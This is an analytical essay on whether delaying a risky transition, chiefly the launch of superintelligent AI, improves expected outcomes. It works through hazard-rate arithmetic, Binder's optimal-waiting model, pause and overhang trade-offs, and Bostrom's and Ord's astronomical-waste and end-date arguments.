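# Whether Delaying a Risky Transition Improves Expected Outcomes

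## What a risky transition is and what delaying it means

A risky transition is a change that a civilisation goes through once, with some chance of irreversible catastrophe and a different level or kind of future if it goes well. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether delaying such a change improves the expected outcome, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Much of the recent argument concerns the launch of superintelligent AI, but the same question applies to the start of a lasting decline in the world's population.

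Superintelligent AI means, roughly, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching it to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. The patient could die on the operating table, but without the operation he runs a small risk of dying from his heart disease every day, and that risk accumulates. If the operation succeeds, he gains many years in better health, and a more skilful surgeon may turn up if he waits. Other writers liken AI development to Russian roulette, which anyone can safely refuse to play. Bostrom argues that refusing to develop superintelligence isn't safe, because about 170,000 people die every day and humanity already faces some risk of extinction from other sources. He seems right that no option is free of risk. But the surgery comparison also assumes,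 among other things, that the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit, which stops being true once people not yet born count.

Population decline begins gradually, some time after women start having fewer than about 2.1 children on average, the number at which each generation replaces itself. At 1.5 children, each generation is about 71 percent as large as the one before, and after ten generations about 3.5 percent of the original number remain. Governments might try to delay the start of such a decline. It could end in a smaller, stable and prosperous population, but it could also never stop, or leave too few people to maintain the technology that protects them. Population decline fits the definition of a risky transition less well than AI does. Fertility can recover, so it is an assumption that the transition happens only "once", and most of the danger comes from the long decline,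 with little from the point at which it begins.

The catastrophe in the definition is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord described two that leave survivors: a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord suggests that an event counts only if it leaves no more than about a tenth of the future's value, which is a strict reading of "most". A plague that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt.

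To measure such losses, Ord draws the future as a curve whose height at each moment is the value of everything happening then, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. (This works only if value can be assigned to particular times and added up, which rules out, for example, judging a future by the average wellbeing of all the people who will ever live.) The expected value of a choice is then the sum of the areas it might lead to, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a near-term existential catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of happening and would leave almost no value. An action that raises the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. The gain equals one percent of the future's value if we survive, however large that value is.

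### How yearly risks add up

A hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate stays at 1 percent, the chance of getting through one year is 0.99, and the chance of getting through a century is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance of a catastrophe within the century is therefore about 63 percent. It is less than the 100 percent you would get by adding the yearly chances, because each yearly chance applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

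What does add up is the hazard. Summing the hazard rate over all the years gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. A century at 1 percent gives H = 1 and P = 63 percent, and so does a millennium at 0.1 percent. Over a decade at 0.1 percent, H is 0.01 and P is almost exactly 1 percent, so for short waits at low hazard simple addition does no harm.

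Halving a large cumulative hazard reduces the probability of catastrophe by less than half. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI development. In its baseline, full-speed development carries a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Half of that hazard comes from keeping dangerous systems running and half from rapid jumps in capability. Removing either half would lower the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5. These numbers follow from the model's parameters, and nobody has measured them. The baseline also puts three quarters of the hazard in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff (the period in which AI climbs through the model's range of capability). If hazard is that concentrated, a delay of a given length could help a great deal at one point and hardly at all at another.

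### Four things that people call delay

The simplest kind of delay is a one-off shift of the date, so that whatever would have happened in 2040 happens in 2045. Ord treats this as the reverse of what he calls an advancement. It moves the whole curve of value over time to the right instead of the left, and he fills the five-year gap with a flat line at today's level of value. That is a natural choice, but it favors delay if things would get worse during the wait.

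A pause holds development at a particular stage. Bostrom divides the time to launch into the years until artificial general intelligence (AGI, which he deliberately defines loosely) is technically ready to deploy, and any further wait that company leaders or policymakers then choose. A launch in year 12 could follow twelve years of slow building, or ten years of building and two of holding back a finished system. Holding back a finished system lets researchers study it directly, and Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks and months after the system exists. But it also means the world has to live with such a system during the wait. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause stops the hazard from further jumps in capability, but the hazard of maintaining systems at the frozen level continues and falls only as safety knowledge grows. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change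 sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall.

When progress is permanently slower, the delay keeps growing. If it runs 1 percent slower, a level that would have taken 100 years takes about 101, and one that would have taken 1,000 years takes about 1,010. Ord calls this a slow-down, whether it comes from an event that hampers progress or a decision not to pursue a development that would have sped it up. True slow-downs may be rare. Ord doubts that many speed-ups are permanent, since the breakthrough behind them would often have come later anyway, and the same doubt seems to apply to slow-downs. A world that runs 1 percent slow for fifty years and then regains its old pace has a one-off delay of half a year. In the economic model of Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth*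 (2025), the choice is over the growth rate itself. Zero growth is one option, and they criticise earlier work for treating it as perfectly safe.

Another option is never to make the transition. Bostrom first compares launching now with never launching, then considers the dates in between. In practice, a ban can be hard to distinguish from a long delay. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban of unlimited duration in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but, as he reads them, would like humanity to build superintelligence eventually. The distinction affects the expected outcome because a successful transition can still make up for a long delay, but if the transition never happens, nothing makes up for its absence and the other hazards keep adding up.

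### One technology or all of them

People who want to delay AI by ten years usually do not want to delay vaccines as well. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an earlier version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use the term "sector-neutral acceleration" for a change that speeds up every field alike. A sector-neutral slowdown would do the opposite, delaying protective technologies along with dangerous ones.

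Delaying one technology relative to others is called differential development. Ord refers readers to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a good account of the principle, which is to slow technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it. The order in which technologies arrive can then matter more than when they arrive. In Bostrom's example, superintelligence would reduce the risks from advanced nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not reduce the risks from superintelligence. A world that gets superintelligence first therefore faces one set of dangers when it might otherwise have faced both. Ord also mentions Carl Sagan's idea that human-made existential risk comes from technology advancing faster than wisdom. If so, a delay that slows both equally does not fix the problem.

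Even slowing the whole economy is a selective delay, because asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and human ageing would continue at the same rate. If every process slowed in the same proportion, nothing would change except the units of time. An argument about growth in general therefore does not settle what to do about one technology. Slower overall growth might be dangerous even if delaying AI alone were safe, or the reverse.

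### State risk and transition risk

*Superintelligence* is also the usual source for the distinction between state risk and step risk, on which much of the argument about delay depends. The EA Forum's short reference entry *State vs. step risk* says that Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction, but another version of the entry there lists a 2013 piece by Nick Beckstead as an earlier mention.

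State risk grows with the time a civilisation spends in a given condition. Asteroids are the standard example, since an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 unless someone deflects it. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from making the change itself, regardless of how long the civilisation waits first. The usual example is the launch of superintelligence. Bostrom compares step risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

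*Agreements Have a Clock* expresses the distinction mathematically. At every moment the hazard rate is the sum of a state part, which depends on how capable the existing systems are, and a step part, which is proportional to how fast capability is rising. If developers cover the same range of capability in half the time, with the same safety knowledge, the state part lasts half as long, so its total halves. The step part is twice as high for half as long, so its total stays the same. Slowing down therefore reduces transition risk only if people use the extra time to improve safety. In the model they do, and a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36.

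Safety progress is the proportion by which transition risk falls in each year of delay. The background hazard is the hazard rate during the delay from every source except the transition.

The EA Forum entry uses the distinction to argue that there is some reason to end a state risk as soon as possible, but no presumption for or against postponing a transition risk. That seems correct. The entry also concludes that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be transition risks, and human-made risks are much larger. The claim that human-made risks tend to be transition risks looks shaky. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but the danger of nuclear war has kept accumulating year after year, as a state risk does. One technology can carry both kinds of risk. With AI, the launch may be a transition risk, while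 the months or years spent alongside nearly superintelligent systems are a state risk. A long population decline also looks like mostly a state risk.

### What goes into the account

This leaves open whose welfare counts. On the person-affecting view, as the term is used here, only the interests of people who already exist count. A delay is then bad for those who die during it and would otherwise have enjoyed the transition's benefits, and good for those who survive because the transition is safer.

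On the impersonal view, the welfare of everyone who will ever live counts, including people whose existence depends on the choice. The loss from extinction then includes all the lives that would have followed, as well as the lives it cuts short.

On either view, a delay changes the value of the waiting years, which people spend under the old conditions, good and bad. It also changes the chance of reaching the transition and surviving it, which is the chance that the world lasts until the transition multiplied by the chance that it then survives. If these are 99 percent and 80 percent, the combined chance is about 79 percent. A longer wait lowers the first chance because of the background hazard, and raises the second if there is safety progress. Finally, a delay changes the value of the future after the transition. That future starts later, and the discount rate determines how much this reduces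 its value. It may also be shorter, depending on whether its end date moves too. The people who eventually make the transition may have better or worse institutions and values than the people who could have made it earlier.

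## When waiting lowers the total risk

The simplest argument for delay looks only at the chance that the world lasts until the transition and then survives it. It runs as follows:

Premise 1: If the transition happened now, it would carry a serious risk of existential catastrophe.

Premise 2: That risk falls while people wait.

Premise 3: The background hazard is low enough that waiting costs less safety than it buys.

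Conclusion: Waiting improves the chance of a good outcome, at least for a while.

The conclusion follows almost trivially, because Premise 3 already contains the comparison. The hard part is to work out how low is low enough, and how long "a while" lasts. (The argument also leaves open who may take such a risk on everyone's behalf. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, wants at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.)

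People disagree widely about Premise 1 for AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a 75 percent risk over a full-speed takeoff. It also cites Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of a 25 percent risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. These figures are all judgments about somewhat different questions. But even a fairly small risk can justify some delay if the other two premises hold.

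### How long to wait

In 2021 Binder published a model of this trade-off for the launch of superintelligence, though the algebra fits any risky transition. In the model, which Bostrom calls minimalist, someone can make the transition at any moment, success is permanent, failure means extinction, and the only aim is to maximise the chance of success.

Let h be the background hazard and p the transition risk on the day of the transition. If h is constant, the chance of surviving a wait of t years is e^(−ht), so the chance of coming through is

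e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor at the proportional rate h. It raises the second factor by the fall in p, divided by 1 − p. Waiting therefore pays as long as

yearly fall in p > h × (1 − p)

The factor 1 − p appears because a catastrophe during the wait destroys a good future only in the cases where the transition would have succeeded. If p falls at a steady proportional rate r, the yearly fall is r × p, and waiting stops paying when p has fallen to

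h / (h + r)

Suppose that the transition risk p starts at 20 percent and falls continuously at a rate of 10 percent a year. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the best time to go is when p reaches 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent, which takes about 30 years. The world has a 97 percent chance of lasting that long and a 99 percent chance of surviving the transition, so its overall chance of survival is about 96 percent. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, the best time to go is after about 8 years, when p is still about 9 percent, and the overall chance is about 84 percent. Going at once gives 80 percent in both cases.

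| Years of waiting | Chance of coming through, h = 0.1% | Chance of coming through, h = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 84% |
| 20 | 95% | 80% |
| 30 | 96% | 73% |
| 50 | 95% | 61% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |

At the lower hazard of 0.1 percent, where the best delay is 30 years, waiting ten years more or less than that adds about a percentage point to the total risk. At the higher hazard, waiting 30 years is worse than not waiting at all.

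The best achievable chance depends only on the starting risk and the ratio of h to r. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the best chance is again 84 percent, but the wait is 79 years instead of 8. Waiting helps only if safety progress is fast enough. Starting from a risk of 20 percent, r has to exceed 0.4 percent a year when h is 0.1 percent, and 4 percent a year when h is 1 percent.

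If the background hazard never falls below some positive level, waiting forever makes catastrophe certain. In Binder's model, it is then better to make the transition eventually, however dangerous it is. If the background hazard were zero and p kept falling, it would be better to wait forever. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the background hazard, which nobody knows well. The hazard may also change during the wait, and Bostrom expects existential risk from technologies other than AI to grow.

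Whether a pause lowers the total risk also depends on when in development it happens. In Gan's numerical scenario, an AI takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. Pausing early adds very little hazard, because the systems already running are fairly weak. If the lab keeps its usual share of computing power on safety research, another month of pause stops lowering the total risk at about month 16. By then the existing system is so dangerous that another month with it adds more hazard than the research removes.

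The threshold also depends on whose survival counts. Suppose a government sees a 1 percent chance each year that an enemy will destroy it, while the background hazard for humanity is 0.1 percent a year. If safety progress reduces the transition risk by 10 percent a year, that government would go ahead once the risk fell to 9 percent, but it would be best for humanity to wait until it fell to 1 percent. A safety technique that anyone can copy might therefore lower the risk just enough to lead such a government to launch too early for humanity.

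### When the waiting years count too

Binder's model gives no value to the years before the transition. The following extension, which adds them, is the author's own algebra. Let u be the value of one year of waiting, W the value of a successful future measured from the day it begins, and d the discount rate. The expected value of making the transition after t years is

(u / (h + d)) × (1 − e^(−(h+d)t)) + e^(−(h+d)t) × (1 − p) × W

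where the first part is the value of the years of waiting and the second is the value of the future after them. Differentiating with respect to t shows that waiting one more year pays if

u/W + yearly fall in p > (h + d) × (1 − p)

The term u/W is the value to people of another year under the old conditions, as a share of the value of success. The yearly fall in p is how much a year of waiting raises the chance that the transition succeeds. On the right, h is the chance of losing everything during that year, and d is the loss from reaching the good future a year later. Both are multiplied by 1 − p because they matter only if the transition would have gone well.

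Setting u and d to zero recovers Binder's condition. Replacing h with ordinary death rates gives the formula behind Bostrom's results on life expectancy.

Suppose a successful future is worth 1,000 years like the present ones, so that u/W is 0.1 percent, and set d to zero. With a background hazard of 1 percent, the best wait grows from about 8 years to about 9. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, waiting longer is always better, because the world would last another 1,000 years on average without any transition, and those years are worth as much as success, so there is no reason to take even a small risk. If success is worth millions of present years, u/W is close to zero and Binder's simpler condition is a close approximation.

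A higher discount rate increases the loss from delay on the right-hand side, but it also shrinks W, which gives the waiting years relatively more weight. Which effect is larger depends on how much better life would be after the transition.

The condition also assumes that W does not shrink with the date, so a successful future is equally long and good whenever it begins. If each year of delay removed a fraction s of its value, the right side would include s along with h and d. For a future of constant quality with a fixed end date 500 years away, a year of delay removes about 0.2 percent of the value, twice the lower background hazard above.

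### Safety comes from work

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is simply an assumption in some models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states racing to build AGI. In its model, safety rises with research time, with diminishing returns but a learning rate that is always above zero, so more time always makes the launch safer. By contrast, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which discusses a long moratorium on advanced AI, warns that progress may be neither quick nor predictable.

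Extra time helps only if people use it, for example to test systems, find better methods or build institutions. In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later system. A month of pause then saves roughly

m × A − w

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still for a month. Gan describes this as the same condition as Binder's, with the research effort during the pause made explicit. If m is zero, the pause only adds exposure.

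His scenario shows how much this can matter. At full speed, the risk of catastrophe over the takeoff is 75 percent. Take a pause of 12 months at the very start, after which development continues at its old pace:

| What the lab does during the pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Moves the computing power for capability research into safety research | 15% |
| Keeps its usual share of computing power on safety research | 40% |
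| Uses all its computing power to serve customers | about 57% |
| Learns nothing | about 76% |

The last two figures are calculated from Gan's formula. In the model, a lab that serves customers still learns at half the usual speed, because some safety knowledge comes from watching systems in use. The 40 percent is an input that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's judgment about a regime of outside safety assessors. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reproduce it, so the table cannot be evidence that safety research works. It does suggest that asking for "a one-year pause" leaves out most of what determines whether the pause helps.

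The speed of safety progress may also vary over time. Bostrom expects an early burst once AGI exists, then about another year of fast progress, several years at the moderate pre-AGI pace, and very little after that. Binder's condition compares going now with going only slightly later, so it can fail today even when a burst of progress further off would make a long wait worthwhile.

Gan tests whether this favours a late pause. Even when safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff, the best time to start a 12-month pause is still the beginning, because knowledge gained early reduces risk for the rest of the takeoff. The best start moves to about month 9 only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless by the end, and even then the risk falls only from 30 percent to 27. This conflicts with Bostrom less than it may seem to, because Gan's takeoff begins when AI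 can already do all of software engineering. His earliest pause is therefore still late by most standards, and his result doesn't support pausing many years earlier.

### What piles up during a pause

A pause usually stops one activity while others continue. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause on AI development, capability could jump suddenly when the pause ends, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. Writers on AI call this unused potential an overhang. People would also have had less practice living with weaker systems. In the worst case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control them.

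In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's pause the lab has four times as much. If it goes back to spending half of that on capability research, the research resumes at about twice its old speed. But if a regulator holds it to the old pace, capability research needs only an eighth of the lab's computing power, and the rest can go to safety. An overhang can therefore make the transition safer or more dangerous, depending on what rules apply afterwards. In the pause that leaves a 15 percent risk, development resumes at the old pace. A similar pause that starts six weeks later, and after which capability research again gets half the computing power, leaves a 20 percent risk. In this model, at least, the rebound cancels only a small part of the benefit.

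*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 essay, disputes that the catch-up would be so fast. A pause on large training runs would reduce demand for chips, research, infrastructure and trained staff, so these would all grow more slowly. Many of the missing steps also have to happen in order, and some would take nearly as long after a pause as without one. The essay grants for the sake of argument that most useful safety work happens in the last couple of years before superintelligence. Even so, an overhang would do serious harm only if developers used it up within months, making this period much shorter than it would otherwise have been.

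The reply is convincing for a pause that affects the whole industry. It is weaker for a ban on training new models that lets companies keep selling old ones, because they would still buy chips to serve customers. The strength of the overhang argument therefore depends largely on how much activity the pause stops.

In a comment on the forum essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, a defender of delay agrees that stopping temporarily and then removing all limits would make a fast takeoff more likely. But the commenter says nobody proposes this, and calls instead for immediate limits on larger and more dangerous models as a first step towards a global moratorium. This answers the objection as it applies to a well-designed pause, but leaves open whether governments would keep the limits in place afterwards.

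### Who makes the transition

Binder's model has only one decision-maker, so p is the risk from that actor's launch. In a world with rivals, the relevant p is the risk from whoever launches first. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could change who that is. Work could go underground or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could shift work from civilian to military projects, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Some parties to an international agreement could cheat.

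The loss from this can easily exceed the gain from waiting. Suppose a careful developer could reduce the risk of its own launch from 20 to 15 percent by waiting, but during the wait a careless rival, whose launch would carry a 40 percent risk, might overtake it. If the chance of being overtaken is above 20 percent, the delay raises the total risk. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

How long a leader could wait safely is uncertain. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the longest pause before the follower overtakes is also 12 months, and it hardly changes when the takeoff is twice as long. This result adds little independent support for the estimate, since the parameters were chosen so that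 the follower would take 12 months to catch up.

In Binder's model, if safety progress cuts the transition risk by 10 percent a year, a one-year delay lowers a 20 percent risk only to about 18 percent. A leader acting alone cannot wait the 8 or 30 years that are optimal in the model, so a delay by one country or company makes sense mainly if safety progress is briefly much faster than 10 percent a year.

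Bostrom still finds this kind of delay relatively attractive. When the front-runner uses up its own lead, nobody has to build an enforcement regime, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more danger of bureaucracy, military control and abuse of power. A strict international prohibition could prevent some of these problems and stop the work from moving abroad. It would also need a powerful enforcement system, and if it worked, development could not continue anywhere.

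The defender of delay in the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire* replies that critics assume international arms control cannot work, even for something they agree might be an existential risk. That complaint is fair against anyone who treats leakage as certain, but the objection can hold even when leakage is far from certain. In the example above, a 20 percent chance was enough.

### Pauses that fail and pauses that never end

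Several other items on Bostrom's list would slow safety progress. A pause that comes too early could look pointless afterwards and make people less willing to pause when it would help. Badly designed rules could keep researchers busy with paperwork. If warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them. AI companies under attack could unite against their critics and sideline safety researchers.

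Other factors would make the waiting years more dangerous. A recession could increase conflict, a campaign for a pause could turn some supporters violent, and the world would remain exposed to dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced. The system used to enforce a pause could also push the world towards totalitarianism.

Bostrom calls these possibilities numerous and "quite plausible" but doesn't assign them probabilities. He also notes that an unsuccessful campaign could do some good, for example by making increased funding for safety research look like an acceptable compromise. The list shows that delay can raise the total risk, but not that it usually does.

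Many of these are failures to pause, so they don't show that a successful pause would be bad. But someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to count these failures too, weighted by how likely they are.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* responds to the objection that a pause could come too early. It argues that people who prefer transparency and outside audits for now, and perhaps a pause later, seldom explain what they would do if an audit found a system too dangerous. The essay calls this position incoherent, which seems too strong. Waiting for evidence is coherent if a pause is still possible when the evidence arrives, but that requires someone to prepare the pause beforehand.

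Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. Each time the launch date arrives, the immediate danger feels more pressing than the distant benefit, so the people in charge postpone again. Postponement could also continue if whoever was in charge was always fairly young and healthy, and so always had personal reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about it happening under a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion.

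Binder's model gives a rough estimate of how much the risk of a permanent delay matters if a transition that never happens counts as a failure. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, the best delay raises the chance of success from 80 to 96 percent, so delaying is worthwhile unless the chance that the delay never ends is above about 17 percent. With a background hazard of 1 percent, that threshold is about 5 percent.

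The rule for ending a pause therefore matters as much as the decision to begin one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would allow a halt to end once humanity has justified confidence that advanced AI development will not cause a catastrophe. If that means waiting until the risk falls to 1 percent, the threshold is about right for a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and safety progress of 10 percent a year. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, the same rule would mean waiting 30 years and would give a 73 percent chance of coming through safely, compared with 80 percent for going ahead immediately.

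## The lives a delay adds and the lives it costs

Binder's model treats a success in year 100 as just as good as a success today. On the impersonal view this may be wrong. A future that starts later may contain fewer people, but the waiting years also contain people, many of whom would never have lived if the transition had come sooner. How much each group matters depends largely on what eventually brings the future to an end. (Pure time preference would change the answer, so suppose that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it.)

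### What a second of waiting costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made the best-known estimate of the lives that a delay costs. His argument rests on five claims:

1. With very advanced technology, an enormous number of people could live in the part of the universe that we can reach.
2. Their lives would be worth living.
3. Each extra worthwhile life adds to the value of the future, no matter when it happens or how many other people exist.
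4. The resources that could support these lives are going to waste now, so the later settlement begins, the fewer people will ever live.
5. An existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of these lives, while any delay that we could realistically cause would lose only a tiny share of them.

For the first claim he considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has roughly 10^13 stars. If 10^10 people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. A century of delay then loses about 10^23 lives. Since a century has about 3 billion seconds, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion (10^13) lives.

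That is Bostrom's cautious figure, and his higher one assumes that computers could run human minds. He uses estimates that one star could power 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain needs about 10^17. The supercluster could then run about 10^38 minds at once, and each second of delay would mean about 10^29 fewer lives. Both figures are very speculative, but his argument only requires them to be huge.

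Bostrom defends the second claim by saying that people commonly think even present lives are worthwhile, and that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. The third claim rules out views on which extra people add no value. He thinks he can weaken it, because the conclusion still holds if a significant part of what matters adds up across people.

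The fifth claim makes reducing risk more important than speed, which the first four alone would put above almost everything else. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people could cause last for years or decades. Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 10 million is 1 percent of a billion. He concludes that, for a utilitarian, maximising expected welfare amounts to following the rule "Minimize existential risk!"

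This maxim favours delay only if waiting lowers the total risk. If waiting raised it, because of the background hazard or a careless rival, the maxim would favour going sooner. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use the phrase for the loss from never expanding into space, although Bostrom's paper introduced it for the loss from expanding late.

### The galaxies that drift out of reach

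*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) estimates how quickly galaxies move beyond our reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even a signal sent today at the speed of light would never reach some galaxies. The region we can still affect has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, with the expansion factored out, and that radius shrinks by about one light year per year. About three galaxies leave the region every year, out of roughly 20 billion.

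This is a loss of about one part in five billion per year. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20 percent. The proportions are nearly the same for spacecraft at any speed between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light. They depend on the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that the analysis would need redoing if the universe's expansion turned out not to be accelerating.

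*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) uses the same figure to argue against a "grand strategy of haste", since what matters is the share of our potential that we lose. A delay that loses one part in five billion of that potential is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by the same proportion. If that chance is 80 percent, the break-even risk reduction for a year's delay is 80 percent of one in five billion, or about one in six billion.

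Each year of delay uses up a larger share of a shorter future. The table shows how much a ten-year delay must reduce a transition risk of 20 percent to break even, assuming that the future after a success has constant quality and is so much better than the present that the value of the years spent waiting is negligible.

| What limits the future | Share lost per year of delay | Fall in risk that justifies ten years of delay |
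|---|---|---|
| A fixed end date a million years away | 1 in a million | 1 in 125,000 |
| A fixed end date a billion years away | 1 in a billion | 1 in 125 million |
| Galaxies moving out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 625 million |

Ord uses the million-year case because that is roughly how long a typical species lasts.

These thresholds are so low that almost any real safety progress would meet them. If the transition risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the first year of waiting removes nearly two percentage points, which is over 100 million times the reduction needed to offset the loss of galaxies. But a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year causes an expected loss five million times as large as the loss of galaxies. On the impersonal view, with a vast future at stake, the loss from starting late therefore hardly matters, and whether to delay depends on Binder's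 comparison between safety progress and background hazard.

### When the end date moves

Bostrom's fourth claim assumes that the resources, such as the energy of stars, run out at the same time whether or not anyone uses them. If a civilisation instead ends because of something it does at a certain stage of its development, a delay postpones the end too, and the years lost to the delay are regained later.

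Ord develops this point in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), where he considers what would happen if all kinds of progress came a year earlier. His proof compares areas under the curve of value over time, and it is easy to reverse so that it describes a delay.

Suppose a curve represents the default future from today to its end. The area under the curve is the total value, M + L, where L is the area under the last year and M is the area under everything before it. Delaying everything by a year shifts the curve one year to the right and fills the gap with a flat strip at today's level, with area E.

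With a fixed end date, the curve now runs past the end, so its last year falls off. The total becomes E + M, which differs from the original by

E − L

With a moving end date, the last year still happens, one year later than before. The total becomes E + M + L, so the change is

+E

If u is the value of a year at today's level and z is the value of a year at the final level, a delay of D years changes the total value by about D × (u − z) when the end date is fixed, and by D × u when the end date moves back by D years too. How value changes between the two levels doesn't affect either result. When the end date is fixed and the delay is long, z has to be the average value of all the years lost at the end.

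A future of five periods, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, shows the difference:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Period 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 15 |
| Delay, fixed end date | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | 11 |
| Delay, moving end date | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |

With the fixed end date, the delay replaces a period worth 5 with an extra period worth 1. With the moving end date, it adds the extra period and loses nothing. Life is worse in periods two through five in both cases, but with the moving end date, the sixth period more than makes up for this.

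The delay lowers the average quality of the periods people live through from 3 to about 2.7, so someone who cared only about that average would still reject the delay.

Ord compares advancing progress under a moving end date to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the great songs sooner but hears one fewer good song. Delay is like adding another decent song near the beginning. A fixed end date is like having to leave at a set time, so the extra song would make the listener miss the best one at the end.

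Ord gives plausible examples of both kinds of ending. The sun burning out, asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions would come at a time that doesn't depend on how fast humanity develops. Nuclear war, using up resources too early and the slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence could come sooner if humanity develops faster. He doesn't say which kind is more likely, and he insists that he isn't arguing against progress. He objects that historians and economists have shown in detail how progress improved people's lives without asking whether it also brings the end closer.

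Economic models often leave out this problem because they assume that the future is infinite. Advancing progress then gives people in each year the benefits of the next, and there is no final year in which anyone loses out. Ord says this reminds him of a Ponzi scheme. The comparison seems fair for a model that relies on there always being another year, but it doesn't show that any particular policy makes the end come sooner.

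A permanent slow-down raises the stakes further. If all progress ran 1 percent slower and the end came correspondingly later, civilisation would spend 1 percent longer at every level of development, and the total value of the future would rise by about 1 percent. For a billion-year future, that is equivalent to 10 million extra years of average quality. This result follows if only the stage of development determines when the future ends. It is hard to believe that slowness alone could be worth so much, which may be a reason to doubt that any real future is so simple. If the end date is fixed instead, a slow-down is harmful when the final years would have been better than the average year, because civilisation would end before reaching its last and best levels.

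### Both end dates at once

A risky transition can combine the two cases. If it goes badly, the catastrophe happens whenever the transition does, so a delay postpones the end. If it goes well, the future may last until the stars burn out, and a delay doesn't change that date.

Suppose that waiting does not change the transition risk p, and ignore the background hazard. One more year of waiting adds a year worth u in either case, and removes a year worth z only if the transition would have succeeded. The expected gain is

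u − (1 − p) × z

With a transition risk of 20 percent, waiting without reducing the risk improves expected outcomes only if the final years are less than 1.25 times as good as the present. If they are 1,000 times as good, each year of delay has an expected loss equivalent to 799 present years. In a billion-year future of that quality, reducing the risk by about one in 1.25 billion would make up for each year's loss.

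If delay postpones the end even after a successful transition, the expected gain from each year of delay is u. Delay is then worthwhile even without any safety progress, and it remains worthwhile as long as the transition risk rises by less than u/W a year, where W is again the value of a successful future.

### What the earlier years are worth

The lives people live during the wait can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all. They may determine whether delay is better if the future after the transition is short, or if delay postpones that future without shortening it. Suppose a successful future would last 100 years at twice today's quality, making it worth 200 years at today's quality. If delay only postpones it, ten years of waiting add 5 percent of its value, as much as raising the chance of survival by five percentage points.

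The same years are tiny compared with a vast future that delay shrinks. In one year, 8 billion people live a total of 8 billion years. Bostrom's cautious estimate puts 10^23 people in a settled supercluster, and together they would live that many years in about 2.5 millionths of a second.

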